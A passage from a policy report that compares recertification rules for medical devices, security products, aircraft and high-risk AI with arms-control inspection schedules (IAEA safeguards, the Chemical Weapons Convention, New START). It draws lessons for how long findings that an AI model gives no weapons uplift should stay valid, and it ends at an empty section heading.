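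*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017) also requires surveillance of the manufacturer's quality system between those dates. The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and visits unannounced at least once every five years, which makes it harder to get one product certified and then build another. The manufacturer must collect evidence from hospitals and patients and summarise it in a periodic safety report, at least yearly for the riskier devices (classes IIb and III) and at least every two years for class IIa. National authorities can order a dangerous device off the market without waiting for its certificate to expire.

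Renewal after five years is lighter than the first assessment. COCIR's *Re-certification under the MDR and IVDR* (2025), an industry association guide, explains that manufacturers must submit a dossier even if the product has barely changed. Reviewers then focus on changes since the last certificate and on experience from use. They consider five years of small changes together, an approach that would also suit an AI model that has had dozens of minor updates.

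The fixed term may not last. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the end of fixed five-year recertification among the proposal's main changes. In September 2026, RAPS's *Convergence* (2026), a conference report from a professional society, still described the changes as proposed. The EU does not appear to have adopted them since, so the five-year maximum still applies.

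Dropping the end date from a hip implant's certificate is reasonable if the design stays the same for a decade. A regulator probably learns more from annual audits and surgeons' reports than it would from another dossier. A state relying on a no-uplift finding would have far fewer such reports, so it would lose more by dropping the end date.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer of AI software may want to retrain it several times a year, and a new application each time would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA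 has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's note on the first final version, suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

Suppose a program monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one deteriorates. Its plan allows the company to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches at least 95% of real emergencies in an agreed test set. A new version that cuts false alarms from 20% to 12% and catches 96% of emergencies is within the plan, so the company can release it at once. Selling the program to predict deterioration 15 minutes ahead would fall outside the plan, because the FDA has never reviewed that use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*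 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the guidance's flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

Neither the plan nor the underlying authorisation has an end date. The manufacturer runs the tests itself, so the arrangement depends on a clear protocol and on the FDA being able to inspect the records.

An AI developer could use a similar plan for changes whose effects are easy to predict, such as a stricter classifier or a move to new chips. Further training is harder to plan for. If the hospital program unexpectedly learned to predict deterioration, the company could leave that function switched off until the FDA had reviewed it. But if a general-purpose model unexpectedly got better at virology, every user would have access to the new skill from the day of the update. A plan for such a model would have to require tests for weapons-related skills after every round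 of training, including rounds meant to improve something else.

### Security products and their patches

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and payment terminals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established the EU's version, the EUCC scheme. A laboratory tests the product, and a certification body then issues a certificate for up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees.

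The certificate identifies the version tested, and the holder promises that every product it sells under the certificate is "strictly identical" to that version. The certificate also records how thoroughly the laboratory looked for exploitable weaknesses, on a scale from 1 to 5. A no-uplift finding likewise needs to identify the version of the model tested and record how thorough the testing was.

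When the product changes, the holder sends an analysis of the effects to the certification body, which decides whether the change is minor or major. After a minor change, the existing certificate stays in force and the certification body adds a maintenance report. A major change requires a new evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* tightened these definitions in December 2025. A change is now major if it "may adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate, so the holder can't treat a change as minor just because nobody has proved it harmful. According to the preamble, a series of minor changes may also count as major if their combined effect on security is significant. Both rules would be useful for AI models.

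The same preamble gives the repair of an exploitable flaw as an example of a major change. That creates an awkward incentive, because a company that fixes its product might have to sell it without a certificate until the new evaluation is finished. The EUCC deals with this through a patch procedure that the laboratory checks during the original certification. If the certificate includes one, the holder can release three kinds of patch straight away, and has five working days to do the following:

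- For a patch to something outside the certified part of the product, report it to the certification body. The certificate stays the same.
- For a minor change agreed in advance, send the patch to the laboratory for review. The certification body then updates the certificate.
- For a confirmed flaw with critical effects on security, send the patch to the laboratory for whatever re-evaluation is necessary. Customers can install it in the meantime.

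If fixing a less serious flaw requires a major change, the holder has to go through the ordinary review. An uplift agreement could apply the rule for critical flaws, including its five-day deadline, to urgent repairs to model safeguards. The rule should cover only repairs that restrict what users can get from the model. Otherwise, a developer could include new capabilities in an emergency update.

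The EUCC also covers re-assessing an unchanged product as attacks improve. The original laboratory tests the product against current attacks, reusing any results that still hold. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later end date. If it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. This re-assessment is the closest existing equivalent to retesting an unchanged model with a new scaffold. The scheme's main weakness here is that it sets no interval for re-assessments. They happen when the certificate holder asks for one or the certification body sees a good reason, so a product might go nearly five years without one.

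Responsibility for finding problems is divided between three parties. The holder has to follow reports of vulnerabilities and analyse any that might affect its product. The certification body monitors complaints and vulnerability reports, while the national authority checks at least 4% of certificates each year. If the authority chose them at random, the chance that it would check a given product at least once in five years would be

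1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%

The authority chooses which products to check based on risk, so it is more likely to check a high-risk product. A country with 20 leading AI models could check all of them.

Correction can still be slow. A holder whose product breaks the scheme's rules gets up to 30 days to propose a remedy. The certification body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a total of one year, which is longer than many AI models remain current. During that time the holder must tell buyers about the suspension and stop advertising the product as certified, but the certificate remains formally valid. Vulnerabilities fall under a separate procedure with no fixed time limit. If the holder's analysis finds a serious vulnerability that nobody can fix, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

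### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines can't fly an aircraft until its design has a type certificate. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets no standard end date for this certificate. The certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date. A design change counts as major unless it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness.

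A manufacturer that learns of a fire, an engine failure or another listed problem caused by a defect must report it to the FAA within 24 hours. If the FAA finds a product unsafe and expects the same fault in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* explains that a directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on use, that it still applies to an aircraft that has been modified, and that an operator breaks the law on every flight until it complies.

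The 737 MAX received its certificate in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically. On 29 October 2018, a faulty activation caused a Lion Air flight to crash, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, this first directive did not change the software but changed the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the plane's stabiliser moved by itself.

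The second crash was on 10 March 2019, when MCAS activated wrongly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight and all 157 people on board died. According to Fehrm (2020), in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, Ethiopia grounded the aircraft that day and China did so the next. The FAA followed on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash. The MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) then replaced the 2018 directive and required new software. Airlines also had to train pilots to handle MCAS failures, partly in simulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020).

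An expiry date wouldn't have prevented the second crash, because a five-year certificate from 2017 would have run until 2022. The approval was also mistaken from the start. The FAA reacted quickly to the first crash but chose a remedy that relied on pilots to cope with the fault. The reporting rules and the directive worked as designed, but the second crash still killed 157 people. An uplift agreement would have the same problem if a developer responded to a bad test result with a weak safeguard and nobody tested whether it worked.

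The FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers' employees. A report described by the Congressional Research Service concluded that schedule, cost and production pressures at Boeing had compromised safety. AI developers test their own models under similar pressure before a launch.

Ethiopia and China did not need the FAA's permission to act. The FAA had given the original approval, so it had more reason than they did to believe in it. States that rely on another government's no-uplift finding should likewise be able to stop relying on it before that government agrees something is wrong.

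Directives can take effect very quickly when the fault is obvious. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA sent operators an emergency directive barring the affected aircraft from flying until they were inspected. It later published the directive as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024).

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

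Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate for a high-risk system lasts up to five years if the AI is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, and up to four years if it is a stand-alone system in a sensitive area, such as biometric identification. A notified body can renew the certificate after a re-assessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements. Many providers of stand-alone systems may assess their own systems, so they don't need a certificate.

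A substantial modification requires a new assessment whenever it occurs. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications, much as under the FDA's plans.

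Like California's rule on modified models, this definition would not cover a better scaffold published by an outsider, though the provider must still monitor its system and correct it if it stops complying. The definition also covers fewer changes than the EUCC's, because a change has to affect compliance, while the EUCC counts any change that may reduce assurance. Testers often need months to show how an update affects uplift, so the EUCC's wording would protect the public better in the meantime.

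Nobody yet knows how well these rules will work, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements before they had taken effect. The requirements will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to those in products from August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The certificates do not cover general-purpose models as such. Developers of those models have separate duties, which they can meet by following the EU Code of Practice.

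### What would work for uplift findings

The EUCC's record-keeping would transfer most easily to AI models. The EU's cybersecurity agency publishes whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired, and which versions it covers. A similar register of no-uplift findings could give the model's hash, the test date and the finding's status without revealing anything dangerous. Certificate holders must also keep a specimen of the product for at least five years after withdrawal. Developers could keep models in the same way, so that investigators could repeat the original test.

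Under the scheme, if a laboratory or certification body breaks its obligations, the national authority must identify every certificate that might be affected and can order new tests. One faulty method could likewise have cleared several AI models, so an agreement should require testers who discover a fault to recheck every model the method cleared. The scheme also requires companies to warn others whose certified products depend on theirs. The same duty would help where a developer has cleared a new model by comparing it with an older one.

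Five-year terms would not work for AI findings, because they suit products and threats that change slowly. In the earlier example, a country's best models gained 4 points a month on a capability scale with a threshold at 50. At that rate, a five-year finding would need a safety margin of 240 points. Even an unchanged model that gained only 1 point a month from better tools would need a margin of 60 points, and a model that scored zero would be only 50 points below the threshold.

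Approvals without an end date depend on regulators seeing failures. For example, twin-engine aircraft can fly up to three hours from an airport only if engine shutdowns across the world fleet stay at or below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, and manufacturers normally report the figures every month. A fleet flying 10 million engine-hours a year at that rate would have about 200 shutdowns. If the rate rose by half, there would be about 300, far more than chance could explain, so regulators would notice the problem, probably before anyone died.

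A rise in weapons help would give no such warning. Suppose a model gives serious help to two would-be attackers a year on average, and changes in the model raise that to three. Even if every case came to light, a year with three or more cases would happen 32% of the time at the old rate, so investigators could not tell from that year's count that anything had changed. A pilot whose engine fails has every reason to report it, but a user who gets weapons help wants to hide it, so most cases would not come to light.

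Incident reports are more useful for findings about hacking than for findings about biology. Cyberattacks are common, victims often notice them, and investigators can sometimes recover evidence of the tools used. In biology, the first visible failure might be an outbreak. A state could therefore rely somewhat more on incidents to trigger new tests for hacking, but it would still need scheduled tests for both, since a careful intruder can stay hidden for months.

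A closed model is easier to take out of service than an aircraft, because the developer can, within hours, change or switch off every copy it runs. Aviation's approach of approving first and correcting later cannot work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the released copies.

In the US, the FAA can also issue a provisional type certificate while full certification is still under way. It restricts how people may use the aircraft and lasts 12 or 24 months, depending on its class. A provisional no-uplift finding might suit AI models released after only a few days of outside testing. It could last a few weeks and allow access only to vetted customers. If the testers hadn't finished by then, the finding would lapse without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous.

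## How do arms control treaties decide when to inspect again?

Arms control inspectors have to plan for a government that may be hiding something and may know when they are coming, whereas product regulators mostly deal with companies that want to keep their certificates. Most arms control treaties combine periodic verification, done at set intervals whether or not anything seems wrong, with event-driven verification, done in response to a change or a suspicion.

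### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspection intervals on how quickly a state could make a weapon from material it had diverted. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 must let the agency verify all their nuclear material, under a system called nuclear safeguards. Inspectors want to discover a diversion before the state has a bomb, so they visit most often where the material is closest to being usable in a weapon.

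The calculation of when to inspect again starts from two figures, the significant quantity and the conversion time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in processing. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's nuclear safeguards glossary lists both, along with the agency's timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion of material.

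| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

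The conversion times rest on the pessimistic assumptions that the state has already built its secret plants, tested its methods and finished every non-nuclear part of the weapon. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. The goals are less cautious. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the weapon's plutonium parts about three weeks before the next one. The goals also set aside no time for other governments to respond, whereas the formula for retesting AI models does.

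The IAEA printed the same conversion times in the 2022 edition. These times depend on chemistry and engineering that change slowly, so the agency could use one set of figures for two decades. The growth rate in an AI agreement, however, might need revising every quarter.

The agency now writes a separate inspection approach for each state, based on the country's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting, how well it cooperates and what inspectors have experienced there. If the agency has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material anywhere in a state, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion and inspect some facilities less intensively. It can do this only for states that have accepted wider inspection rights than the basic agreement provides. It first drew this conclusion in 1999.

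### How thorough each visit has to be

Frequent inspections are of little use if each one would probably miss a diversion of nuclear material. When the IAEA plans how many items to check, it aims for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of a given amount at its "high" level and a 20% chance at its "low" level. It usually keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four of them to get a significant quantity. If inspectors open *n* containers at random, the chance that they find at least one of the four is

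1 − C(196, *n*) ÷ C(200, *n*)

where C again counts the ways of choosing a sample. They would have to open 87 containers for a 90% chance, but only 11 for a 20% chance.

Inspectors making twelve monthly visits at the low level would have a 93% chance of finding the loss by the end of the year, if the containers stayed empty and they drew a new sample each time. That figure is misleading because the state might need only a few weeks to make its weapon parts, so a year of light checks does not replace one thorough check made in time.

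A state could also take nuclear material a little at a time. The agency therefore plans separately for abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, and protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up over an accounting period. Inspectors visit frequently to catch abrupt diversion, and they check for protracted diversion by comparing everything that entered and left a facility with what is still there. A series of AI updates poses the same problem when each is too small to count as a material change.

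### Routine, ad hoc and special inspections

The IAEA's model agreement for these states, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, dates from the early 1970s and provides for three kinds of inspection. The last row of the table describes a fourth kind of visit, which the agency added in 1997.

| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the state's first report and later changes, and material crossing its borders | Wherever the report or an inspection indicates nuclear material | 1 week, or 24 hours for border transfers |
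| Routine | Check that records, reports and material agree | Agreed "strategic points" | 24 hours for most sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, otherwise 1 week |
| Special | Follow up an unusual event, or information that the agency finds inadequate | Extra places, with the state's agreement | As soon as possible after consultation |
| Complementary access | Check for undeclared material and resolve inconsistencies | Any place on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site |

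States worried about the burden on their nuclear industries, so the agreement limits routine inspections. A small facility, with no more than 5 "effective kilograms" of material, gets at most one a year. For a plutonium plant the yearly limit is

30 × √E person-days

where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. For plutonium these are the same as ordinary kilograms. A plant with 400 kg can receive up to 600 person-days of inspection, and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200, so four times as much plutonium only doubles the limit. No plant of this type has a limit below 450 person-days.

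The agency may carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them at random. The advantage is easy to calculate. If inspectors come on the first of every month, a state can take metal on the second and have ten clear days to convert it. If they come at random times, averaging once every 30 days, the chance of a visit within any ten days is

1 − e^(−10/30) ≈ 28%

That is still low, but under the fixed timetable it was zero. The agreement makes inspections somewhat less surprising, because the agency is supposed to tell the state, where practicable, the general periods when it expects to inspect.

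States also have to report events between visits. They must send details of inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes occurred. They must report without delay if they may have lost more material than an agreed limit, or if a change in containment has made unauthorised removal possible. Before modifying a facility in a way that matters for nuclear safeguards, they must send the new design early enough for the agency to adjust its procedures. The agency also re-examines design information when operating conditions change, when verification technology improves or when experience suggests a better method.

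### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. By the 1980s, IAEA inspectors were visiting its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and finding the declared reactor fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely visit.

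The earlier findings had been correct. Inspectors had looked for missing fuel and none was missing. But governments that took this to mean Iraq had no weapons programme were relying on an untested conclusion. More frequent visits would not have helped, because inspectors cannot find what is in a building they never enter. A no-uplift finding likewise covers only the models that a state submits for testing.

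The interval between inspections also mattered. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had been checking, and to use it in a single weapon. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the work. The agency estimates that converting such fuel takes at most about three months, so Iraq could have done it between visits six months apart.

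In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states to declare much more, including their uranium mines. The protocol also created complementary access, which lets inspectors ask to see a building on a nuclear site without making an accusation. The agency may not use this access "mechanistically or systematically". The protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have accepted it, and a state that refuses can still comply fully with its basic agreement.

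### North Korea's refusal

North Korea's agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation, but laboratory analysis of samples from ad hoc inspections suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made.

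In February 1993, the head of the agency, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military installations. The agency's governing board gave North Korea a month to comply, and on 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the special inspection never took place.

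In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors select and preserve the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history, so that evidence was lost. In January 2003 it announced for the second time that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

The special inspection did not establish the facts, because *INFCIRC/153* makes extra access depend on the state's agreement. The board can declare that access is essential and urgent, but inspectors cannot force their way in. The state's refusal still alerted other governments and started the process that brought the case to the Security Council. The agency could request the inspection because its ad hoc inspections had already produced samples that contradicted the declaration.

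### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. How often inspectors visit and how much notice they give depend on the class of facility, because the negotiators had to cover thousands of ordinary factories as well as weapons stockpiles. The convention lists the chemicals of greatest concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few or no peaceful uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

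| Facility | Notice | Limit on routine inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons stores and destruction plants | 24 hours | None, and instruments monitor the site |
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | No fixed number |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 2 a year for each site |
| Schedule 3 and other large chemical plants | 120 hours | 2 a year for each site, and a national limit |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 72 hours' notice for the initial inspection of facilities in the first two rows. It also requires systematic verification, through on-site inspections and instruments, wherever a state stores or destroys chemical weapons.

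The national limit in the last row is three inspections a year plus 5% of the country's declared sites in those classes, up to 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year, and at that rate each site would be inspected every 12.5 years on average. A country with 1,000 sites can receive only 20, which raises the average interval to 50 years. The main effect is probably to make owners keep their records in order, since they do not know which site will be inspected next.

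Inspections also depend on whether inspectors can travel. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the country received 25 inspections in 2019, but only seven in 2020 and ten in 2021, when the pandemic disrupted travel. The number rose back to 22 in both 2022 and 2023. India received 383 inspections in total from 1997 to June 2024.

### Challenge inspections

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member that suspects another of a violation demand a challenge inspection "anywhere" on that member's territory. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all members of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of 41) vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

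The timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* is fast by diplomatic standards.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The state learns which site they will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | Talks at the point of entry about the site's boundary end |
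| Within 36 hours | Inspectors reach the boundary |
| Within 108 hours | Inspectors get access inside |

With the minimum notice, up to five days can pass between the warning and the inspectors' entry. A state could not easily clean a factory of chemical traces in that time. While they wait, the inspectors may take air and soil samples at the boundary, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. Once inside, they negotiate the extent of their access. The state may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to them. These terms suit a chemical plant better than a data centre, where the evidence would be on the computers that the state may log off.

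No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. Governments seldom explain why they decided not to do something, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork.

The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not seem to believe that the threat of inspection has made states comply. Syria did keep undeclared weapons for more than a decade.

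Another explanation is that an accuser has more to lose than to gain. It must name the site and provide the appropriate information behind its concern, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused government has an official report to wave about. Suppose the accuser is 80% sure that a site is illegal, and inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding proof if it was. After a clean inspection, the accuser should still be

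(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

sure, but other governments would probably regard the matter as closed. The council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right, and can consider making it pay some of the cost.

Members also have gentler options, such as asking the other state for clarification, which it must provide within ten days, or inviting OPCW experts to their own territory, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Many may also fear retaliatory inspections of their own military bases and chemical companies.

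States are probably this cautious mostly because they fear a false all-clear and have easier routes. The voting rule doesn't explain their caution, since it makes an inspection hard to stop. Because nobody has ever made a request, the first would look like an extraordinary accusation, which makes states even more reluctant. Officials and analysts have also long worried that the procedure would lose its credibility through disuse.

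### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avert American air strikes (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). Inspectors verified the destruction of the declared stockpile, but from 2014 the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete.

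The OPCW therefore kept the Syrian case open. Its council has required monthly reports since September 2013, and *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) is one of roughly 150 issued by May 2026. A special team kept questioning Syrian officials and taking samples, and the government amended its declaration more than a dozen times. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. Suspicion about past work also led the council to order twice-yearly inspections of two research sites in November 2016.

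These checks showed that the declaration was unreliable, but inspectors did not find the hidden weapons until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations. Some were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the OPCW's head at the time said the discovery confirmed what his staff had repeatedly concluded since 2014.

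Nobody had requested a challenge inspection in the meantime, but members didn't need one to have further Syrian sites inspected, because the council's 2013 decision already let them name sites. Governments may have lacked precise locations, without which the right to inspect anywhere was of little use, or they may have doubted that Assad's officials would leave anything to find.

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, five years after suspending them. By September, the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that the new finds still required a corrected declaration, and that Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts a completely accurate one will ever be possible. The difficulty is partly due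 to fighting in the region, which forced inspectors to leave in March.

On 23 November, Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The OPCW's new head told staff that operations would pause in December, and the organisation may have to suspend the destruction of weapons in Syria.

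### New START's quota and notifications

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It let each side make up to 18 inspections a year and choose where to use them, rather than setting an inspection interval for each base. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for sites with only non-deployed equipment.

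Between inspections, each side had to notify the other when it moved, converted or destroyed a missile or bomber, in many cases within five days. The two sides also exchanged complete data on their forces twice a year. By February 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

The two methods depended on each other. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. Ten inspections a year, each of one missile chosen at random, would have a

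1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of finding at least one of them, rising to 88% after two years. Without the declared numbers, inspectors would have had nothing to compare with what they saw. Without the inspections, either side could have declared whatever it liked.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. For nearly three years, the United States and Russia kept exchanging data that neither could check on the ground. Satellites can count missile silos, but not the warheads inside a missile. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending most notifications. The United States withheld its own notifications in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

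The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so a member that suspects a violation can only consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council.

### Why suspicion needs a schedule

Periodic verification is good at catching changes in what a state has declared, such as missing plutonium or an extra warhead. It can also deter cheating at sites that inspectors rarely visit, as long as nobody can predict the next inspection. It is poor at finding what a state has not declared. In Iraq, inspectors could have doubled their visits and still not learned about the secret programme.

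Event-driven verification lets inspectors go to an undeclared site when evidence points there, but it has a poor record against unwilling governments. North Korea refused such an inspection. Inspectors gained full access in Iraq only after a military defeat, and in Syria only after a change of government. A right to inspect anywhere therefore achieves less than the treaty text suggests, unless refusal has consequences.

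The right to inspect on suspicion is even less useful without regular checks, because somebody has to notice a reason for suspicion. In North Korea, samples from ad hoc inspections contradicted the country's declaration. In Syria, repeated visits and interviews kept raising questions that went unanswered. Regular checks also give inspectors a record of what was normal, and without it they may not recognise a change.

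Intelligence agencies can also raise suspicions, and satellite photographs were important to the case against North Korea. But few countries have such satellites, and the rest would have had to trust America's interpretation of the pictures. The IAEA's own samples gave them evidence that did not come from a party to the dispute.

Scheduled inspections are also easier politically, because no country has to accuse another of a violation and defend the accusation, as it would when requesting a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, India alone received 383 routine inspections in about 27 years, while there were no challenge inspections anywhere in the world. New START avoided much of this difficulty by giving each side a quota of inspections. The inspecting side did not have to explain why it had chosen a particular base, so it could follow up a suspicion without revealing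 it.

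## How could an AI agreement combine scheduled and triggered tests?

An AI agreement could copy the usual arms control arrangement. Developers would declare each new version of a model, inspectors would test it on a schedule, and other states could demand an extra test if they suspected a problem. Several published proposals describe parts of such a system. They mainly cover how to prove that a test was genuine, and none appears to set a limit on how long its result stays valid.

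### What the published proposals cover

Baker, Kulp and colleagues come closest to a schedule in their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One of their sample rules would have states test frontier models at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance. Like the compute interval in Anthropic's old policy, this rule could fail to prompt a new test when an unchanged model gets a better scaffold, unless somebody reran the benchmark.

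Baker and colleagues also expect states to check each other's declarations periodically, but let the states decide how often. They estimate that cost rises roughly in proportion to the speed of detection, so monthly checks would cost about six times as much as checks every six months. The paper focuses on how to verify a rule and mostly leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to others. It calls for periodic reassessment of thresholds, but does not appear to call for reassessing the results of past tests.

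Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI does. Their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes a registry that would record each model's fingerprint (a hash or similar identifier), developer and test results. It also suggests that an agreement could subject registered algorithms to tests that have not been invented yet. A developer hiding something would then have to expect a better test to expose it eventually. If the same rule applied to models, inspectors could reopen any finding, but the proposal does not appear to include an expiry date or a list of events that would require them to.

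The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, lists three main goals for verification in its *Summary* (2026): tracking AI chips, checking that nobody is using them for large training runs, and certifying test results. The full report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), notes that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. A tamper-proof record of changes could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one, or testers could repeat their tests on the released model. Both methods would help keep a finding up to date, but Scher and Thiergart discuss them as ways to confirm that testers examined the right model and do not address how long a result should last.

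*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting research that leads to more capable general models, which would avoid much of the problem. The agreement would start with transparency measures and build up to the full restrictions, because past arms control also developed in stages. A testing agreement could likewise start with declarations, which need little new technology, and add joint tests later.

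In academic work on company evaluations, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how thorough a repeat test should be depends on how much the model has changed. After a minor update, testers may need only to question the model and read its answers. After a significant jump in capability, they should also see some of its internal calculations and be able to train it further. But somebody has to decide whether an update is minor before testers have the access they would need to find out.

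### Arms control methods applied to a model

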